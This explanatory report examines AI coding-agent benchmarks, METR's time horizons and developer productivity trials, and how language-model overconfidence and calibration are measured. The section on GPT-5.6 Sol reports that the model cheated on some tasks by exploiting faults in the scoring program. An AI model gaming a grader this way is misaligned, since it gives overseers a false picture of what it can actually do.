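Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the researchers built the benchmark. They started with 37,463 distinct requests from 26,314 real sessions with coding agents and picked out those in which the user had clearly struggled, by rephrasing the request, sending repeated instructions or undoing the agent's changes by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks from these and wrote 2,331 acceptance criteria, which the agents could not see. The grader inspected the code and tried out the modified app in a browser. A separate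 checker re-examined favourable results to catch features that looked right but did nothing.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models. It met 69.9% of a task's criteria on average, but met all of them in only 72 of the 273 tasks (26.4%). It completed 41% of the tasks that involved local edits (whose instructions could include images, recordings or documents), but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated changes across a whole codebase. These percentages imply about 100 local-edit tasks and 173 codebase-wide ones.

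menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l'IA* explains that the researchers deliberately favoured difficult requests and that no user was there to correct the agent along the way. Selecting requests based on past trouble with agents will make any agent look worse than selecting them at random would, so these figures do not mean that agents fail three-quarters of everyday requests.

### How 70% and a quarter describe the same work

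*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, defines both a partial and a complete score. The partial score is the share of criteria the agent meets in each task, averaged over all tasks. The complete score counts only tasks in which the agent meets every criterion.

A partial score of 70% is compatible with any complete score from zero to 70%. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks with ten criteria each. If it meets all ten criteria in one task and six in each of the others, it meets 28 of 40, or 70%, but finishes only one of the four tasks. If it meets seven criteria in every task, its partial score is still 70%, but it finishes none. In a larger set of tasks, both scores would be 70% if it met every criterion in 70% of the tasks and none in the rest.

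Where the complete score falls in that range depends on whether an agent's failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks. The Alibaba benchmark has an average of 2,331/273, or about 8.5, criteria per task. If GPT-6 Astra had a 69.9% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be:

0.699^8.5 ≈ 0.05

If GPT-6 Astra's failures on the criteria were independent, it would have finished about 5% of the tasks, or 13, instead of 72. The figure would be somewhat higher in practice because tasks with fewer criteria are easier to complete. But independent failures would produce the actual rate of 26.4% only if a typical task had fewer than four criteria, so the failures must cluster in some of the tasks.

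The table shows the same calculation for five of the models, using the scores that Arab48 reports. The last column, calculated from the two scores, is the average share of criteria that a model met in the tasks it did not finish.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed | Expected if failures were independent | Criteria met in unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% | 5% | 59% |
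| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 3% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% | 3% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% | 2% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 48% |

Most of the unfinished tasks were not close to complete. GPT-6 Astra met 59% of the criteria on average in the tasks it left unfinished, which leaves three or four unmet in a typical task. Claude Opus 5 did equally well on its own unfinished tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's lead comes from finishing more tasks.

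Clustering would be likely if some requests were much harder than others, and all ten models did worse on requests that combined three or four kinds of change than on those that involved one or two. Criteria within a task can also depend on the same piece of code. If an app fails to save a new order, the order will also be missing from the list, the total and the exported file, so one fault causes the app to fail four criteria.

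### Which score to use

Someone who wants a working app will usually care more about the complete score. In an example from menow.fr, a price changes in a table but not in the total below it, so nobody can rely on the result even though most of the work is done. A programmer who plans to finish the job may find the partial score more useful, provided the missing parts are easy to find and fix. Neither score reflects how serious a failure is, since a wrong total and a misplaced label each count as one criterion. FrontierCode's rule of giving zero for failing an essential criterion is a compromise between the two scores.

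The gap between the scores can be much wider. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark published in November that places agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments comes with 26 simulated colleagues, who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. An agent that never asks the right colleague can write good code and still miss part of the job. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments, or at most eight.

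Complete scores are hard to compare between benchmarks because they depend on how many criteria the testers write. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of them on 41% of tasks with 8.5 criteria. *ARE-bench* has 1,173 criteria for 75 tasks, or nearly 16 each, and the same agent would complete only 19% of tasks with that many.

Complete scores also magnify the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an agent has met, a perfect solution to a task with 8.5 criteria has a 77% chance of counting as complete. The second check in the Alibaba benchmark looked for false passes, so it does little to prevent false failures.

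A programmer given one attempt and graded on a hidden list of criteria would probably miss some of the criteria and lose points too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches. The Alibaba results compare ten models with one another, not with a programmer.

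## Comparisons with programmers at work: human baselines and trials

Headlines about AI and programmers often merge three questions: whether AI working alone beats a programmer, whether a programmer with AI beats one without it, and whether AI now writes most of the code. The answers can differ. If an AI wrote most of a company's code and programmers spent their days correcting it, the answer to the third question would be yes, but the answers to the first two might be no. The first can be tested by comparing AI with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The second can be tested in a trial where programmers work with and without AI. The third only requires counting how much of the code AI wrote.

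### Two hours on a hiring test

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it announced that the model had outscored every human candidate on a take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster. This is a better human baseline than most benchmarks have, because the candidates did the same task as the model and were motivated to do well by the prospect of a job.

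But the conditions favoured the model. The time limit was two hours, and a person needs part of that to understand unfamiliar code, which a model can read in seconds. Anthropic also let the model make several attempts in parallel and selected among them, which no candidate could do. According to a footnote in the announcement, the model working in Claude Code without a time limit only matched the best candidate. Anthropic later wrote that people with unlimited time could still do better than the model.

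The result supports only the claim that the model could do more on this task in two hours than any applicant. It doesn't show how the model compares with performance engineers in general, since the best of them may never have applied to Anthropic. Anthropic noted that the test doesn't measure collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years.

### Beating a stored expert solution

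Most comparisons with experts have no live opponent. In one such test, which EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The model could check its progress on development data while improving its program, and separate, hidden test cases determined the final score. It won by more than five points on 72 of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the expert solutions on 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61.

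Each system made only one attempt at each task, so chance could explain the gap between 86 and 81, but it doesn't plausibly explain beating most of the expert solutions. The article names no organiser, so readers can't check who the experts were or how long they worked, which is a bigger problem.

Beating published solutions can be easier than it sounds. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested whether four agents, all now old, could improve on published scientific methods in 20 benchmarks. The agents' average improvements ranged from 4.4% to 10.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average because of a few very large gains, including one of 64.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on more benchmarks.

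Agents have done worse where specialists compete to build the best possible solution. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026) announces a competition in operations research, which covers problems such as routing and scheduling. It cites four benchmarks in which agents trailed expert algorithms and commercial software for such problems. The agents were weakest at performing consistently from one problem to the next. One of the benchmarks dates from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

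Results also depend on what counts as a win. In the optimisation tasks of *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues required agents to produce correct output and a larger speedup than the reference solution at every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 34.7% of its attempts, and four of the 18 tasks were not solved by any model. In the test with 86 wins, the same model had to beat the expert only once per task, at the end.

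### MirrorCode's estimate of human time

The claim that an AI is many times faster than a programmer requires a figure for the programmer's time, which is often a guess. In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to reproduce gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The researchers estimated that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody timed one doing it.

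The task also suits AI models because a solution has to reproduce the original program's output exactly, so nobody has to decide what the new program should do. The programs are open source, so a model may also have seen their code in training. The developers told The Decoder that their first checks suggested memorisation did not dominate the results, but that they could not rule out some effect.

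The 14-hour figure comes from one of the model's successes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No model rebuilt any of the largest programs. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so much of that work might be useful to a programmer who could finish it, but a fair estimate of the time saved would still have to include those attempts.

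### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon also uses human time, but as a measure of how difficult a task is. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, with estimates where it has no measured time, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

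A horizon of 11 hours means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, so it does not equal a person on them. The model might finish such a task in a few minutes, so the horizon is not the time it can work without help, though people often read it that way. The figure also depends on whom METR timed, since someone who has worked on a project for years may be much faster than a skilled newcomer.

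The measure is most useful for comparing models over time. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the trend since 2024 then looked faster, at about tenfold a year, which would mean doubling every 3.6 months.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

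None of these choices is neutral. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, which may be untrue for tasks within its ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because this removes many likely failures from the data. Counting those attempts as successes measures how often the model can get a passing score, not how often it produces working software.

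The choice greatly affects how capable the model appears. If b is 1 in the formula above, the predicted chance of success on a 40-hour task is 22% with the lowest horizon, 64% with the middle one and 87% with the highest. Few of METR's tasks take a person close to 71 hours, so the two higher figures also depend on extending the curve beyond most of the data. The lowest is the safest of the three for judging what the model can do honestly, though it may be too low.

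### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

A model's performance alone is a poor guide to how much it helps a programmer, who has to write instructions, wait for the output and check it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier experiments that found speedups of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. In the first, programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see, and models had probably encountered many similar programs in training.

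Becker and colleagues at METR instead ran a randomised trial on real work. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had already worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 jobs they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

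Defining each task before the coin flip prevented a common error. Other studies count lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues measured the change in time for a task as:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The time included any revisions after another developer reviewed the code. To reduce noise, the analysis adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (S = +0.19).

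The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%, although the measured effect was a 19% increase. They had reported the time for each task themselves, so their own records contradicted their belief. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

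To find out why, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no clear evidence for nine. Several of the likely causes are specific to these developers and projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models.

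The trial is good evidence that programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. It is weaker evidence about the size of the slowdown, because the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The trial also used models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later ones might speed up the same developers in the same projects.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR (2026) tested that possibility in a larger trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The method was much the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

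| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It mainly worries that the trial lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

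More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial missed some of AI's most enthusiastic users. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only two tasks where it helps and five where it doesn't, and the measured saving is only 14%.

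Other problems make the results harder to interpret. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to report how long the original task had taken. Others said they did better or more thorough work in one condition than in the other. If so, the difference in time does not fully measure the difference in productivity.

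In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the independent blogger TFD (2026) used METR's data to estimate how much the selection of tasks and developers could affect the measured speedup. The overall speedup was 6%. It rose to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and to 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD estimated that the overall speedup would be 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data.

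TFD presents this as a rough exercise because nobody has data on the missing tasks. The figure could be much too low. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two reduces the time by 90%, far more than any reduction in TFD's calculation, and even a modest number of such tasks would raise the average considerably.

METR is considering other designs, each with drawbacks. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from holding any back, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none would remove some of the selection among tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to go without AI.

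### What programmers report about themselves

Surveys do not require anyone to work without AI, and their figures are much higher. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. The two estimates can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

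The respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial in which developers had misjudged AI's effect. If so, the survey answers depend on expectations as well as experience.

The trial and the survey do not directly contradict each other, because they involved different people, and someone can get more done, or do more valuable work, in a week without finishing a given task sooner. But in the original trial, the programmers' beliefs about how much AI had sped them up differed from the measured effect by almost 40 percentage points. A self-reported speedup is therefore weak evidence that a programmer with AI outperforms one without it, even when many people report one.

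### What the share of AI-written code measures

Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. A headline in The Decoder about the same disclosures puts the share at over 90%. Both figures are Claude's share of all the code that entered the company's projects. They do not reflect who decided what to build, who checked the code, or whether anyone would have written it without AI.

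AI can write most of the code mainly by adding to what people write, so a high AI share does not necessarily mean that people write less. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%, which would be 1.6 times the old total. If Claude wrote 90%, the human share would be 0.8 times the old total. The true figures are uncertain.

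Eight times as much code also does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before 2025, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion, notes that others at METR disagree, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

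The assumption about the lines of code is the weak point. Suppose a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much useful code would then multiply output by 2.8. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code is only four times as large, and output doubles. If it needs four times as many lines, output is multiplied by 1.4. Counting merged lines can't distinguish between these cases.

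Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since it makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it. According to METR's account of its follow-up trial, Claude Code had written about 4% of changes on GitHub. That figure leaves out other AI tools, but the share at Anthropic is still a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

### Twelve times as productive

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic employees had answered informal Slack polls about the company's most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that they rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the figure at "up to" 12 times.

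METR considered these answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae, its reasons were that employees had put little effort into their answers and that an individual's improvement is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. For example, if an employee correctly estimates that AI makes their work 12 times as fast, but half of a research project consists of waiting for experiments to run, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast.

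METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

For its main estimate in November, METR relied on other evidence, including Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

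METR described its employee interviews and surveys as hard to interpret but consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also learned in the interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not yet through fully autonomous work. The report therefore supports the claim that researchers get more done with AI, but not the claim that AI alone could replace them.

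The twofold estimate also has weaknesses. It measures the improvement of Anthropic's models, not the output of its programmers, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. There was also no control group working without AI during the same months. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, but ruling out that one cause is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

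Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details would help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

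A controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would give a better answer. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment extremely informative but hard to organise. METR had already run into one difficulty in its follow-up trial, because the people who believe they gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

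## How overconfidence is measured on questions with known answers

In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The other public claim is that AI models are similarly overconfident. This is easiest to test on questions with known answers. Counting right answers is simple, but confidence is harder to measure because there are several ways to get a figure for it.

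### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number. Michael and colleagues told eleven models to give the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer was right. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. This method works even when the tester can't see a model's internal calculations, but the models often rounded, as people do. The six chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, while the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%.

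Researchers can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If a question has options labelled A to D, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) examined the probabilities of three early models on question answering and found them poorly calibrated.

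Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with larger models from Anthropic. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided it could see the lettered options before answering, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both its accuracy and its calibration worse. A model further trained to be helpful and harmless also appeared badly calibrated, although a single mathematical adjustment largely fixed this on three tests.

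Token probabilities work less well for answers in free text. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model assigns each wording its own probability. Michael and colleagues ran into a different problem with reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to come next, however poor the reasoning was.

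Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the model was given no examples, but reasonably calibrated when it was given 20. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

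A tester can also ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as the confidence figure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement was a useful warning. Agreement is less reliable as a sign of knowledge. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, but there is only one.

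All these methods judge a particular answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know". For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The resulting predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. The predicted probability also rose when the tester added a document containing the answer.

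P(IK), the probability that "I know", can be high even when a model is guessing. A model asked for any composite number up to 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking at random, so a P(IK) of 75% would reflect luck. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may learn which questions are hard in general instead of learning what it knows itself.

These methods can give different confidence figures. For the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare them, token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated figures. The wording of the request can also affect the figure, so a claim that a model is overconfident should include how the tester measured confidence.

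### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer:

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 40% | right | 0.36 |
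| 10 | 40% | wrong | 0.16 |

Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of right answers. Here the average confidence is 72% and six of the ten answers, or 60%, are right, so the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by grouping answers with similar confidence and ignoring the direction of each group's error:

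ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The model was right on 75% of the answers it gave 90% confidence, on 50% of those at 70%, and on 50% of those at 40%. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. This is larger than the overconfidence of 0.12 because the model was underconfident in the last group. ECE depends on how the tester forms the groups. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each group, while Michael and colleagues had each group cover an equal range of confidence, so ECE figures from different studies are not strictly comparable.

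The Brier score is calculated without grouping the answers. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between that result and the stated confidence. The last column of the table adds up to 2.52, so the Brier score is 0.252. Lower scores are better, and a model that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For these ten answers, the AUROC is 0.625.

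Suppose the model had instead stated 60% confidence for every answer. Its average confidence would equal its success rate, so its overconfidence and ECE would both be zero. Its Brier score would be 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is also better than before. But despite this perfect calibration, its AUROC would be 0.5, because giving the same figure for every answer doesn't help a user decide which ones to check.

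Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. A tester who knew these results could replace 90% with 75%, and both 70% and 40% with 50%. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but the AUROC would stay at 0.625.

In the P(IK) results, a predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.194 on arithmetic. Training on more tasks, including arithmetic, raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.99, but cut the Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained predictor had already ranked the sums well by whether the model would get them right, but its percentages were inaccurate. On a story-completion test, it did badly on both measures. Its AUROC was 0.61, and its Brier score was 0.431, which is much worse than the score from always stating 50%.

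### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they committed to the main analyses before seeing the results. Their overall finding of overconfidence combines six very different question sets. The table gives averages across the eleven models, calculated from the study's figures for each model.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% |
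| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. The unweighted average gap across the six rows is 7 points, but the paper reports 9 points overall, presumably because it weights the sets differently.

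The difficulty of a question set depends on the model. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles with an average confidence of 86%, so it was overconfident by 50 points. The newer o3 solved 97% of the same puzzles with an average confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident by 15 points.

The models wrote their own answers in the other sets, but in HaluEval the testers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told each model that the answer was its own. A model that could perfectly separate true answers from false ones would have averaged 52% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, while o3 averaged 54%.

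Question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model is given an American's sex and current age. It predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables provide the actual probability. On average, models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the actual probability was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

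Accuracy rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence rises in a straight line with accuracy between these two results, overconfidence changes to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. If confidence varies less than accuracy across questions, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without a general tendency toward overconfidence. They did not give their questions to people, so the study does not establish whether models or people are more overconfident.

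Noise does not explain every difference between models. On LifeEval, all eleven models guessed about equally well, with average success rates between 48% and 55%, close to the best possible 57%. Yet Claude Haiku 3 stated 80% confidence on average, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 53%. The reasoning models were also much better than the others at recognising which versions were hard. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

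Some models may have memorized the life tables, but the hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no sign of this. They also left out 54 responses in which a model hedged, for example by answering "maybe". This removed some expressions of doubt, but too few to change the averages much.

### The "Dunning-Kruger" claim

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves the most. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, a paper that attracted attention in March 2026, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave four models 6,000 questions each and concluded that weak models show a similar pattern.

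The models differ widely in overconfidence, but most of the difference comes from their accuracy. The last column of this table shows how overconfident each model would be if it always stated 95% confidence, regardless of the question.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Overconfidence if always 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 19.6 |
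| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 71.7 |

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if every model's confidence is similarly high, the least accurate model must be the most overconfident. Four models with no ability to assess themselves would therefore have produced a neater "Dunning-Kruger effect" than the four real ones did. The pattern didn't hold among the more accurate real models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 but also more overconfident.

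Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was overconfident by 1 point on science questions and by 42 on open-ended trivia. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending for a passage, it was underconfident by 9. Its competence relative to the other models cannot explain such large differences between its own results.

The data also appear to contain errors. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where random guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options. The model's answers were more likely misread than that bad. Ghosh and Panday also report a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, but the maximum possible is about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 86.0. They treat this variation as a sign of good judgement.

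The paper supports a narrower conclusion, that these models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best calibrated of the four, had a correlation of only 0.14. This is close to the model that always states its average success rate, and it is a more serious problem for users than a Dunning-Kruger effect would be.

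### Why a test-taker should guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to guess when they should say "I don't know". A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than an abstention.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 right, and scores 64. The second ranks higher on the leaderboard even though it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

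Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it can't fix a bug scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken patch.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring answers as follows:

- right answer: +1
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)
- "I don't know": 0

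If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering only when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, presumably by mistake, since its formula gives 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 and should answer. With t = 0, there is no penalty, so guessing is always worthwhile.

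Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error would do. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this practice. A few separate tests for false answers would do little if developers still competed mainly on scores that reward guessing.

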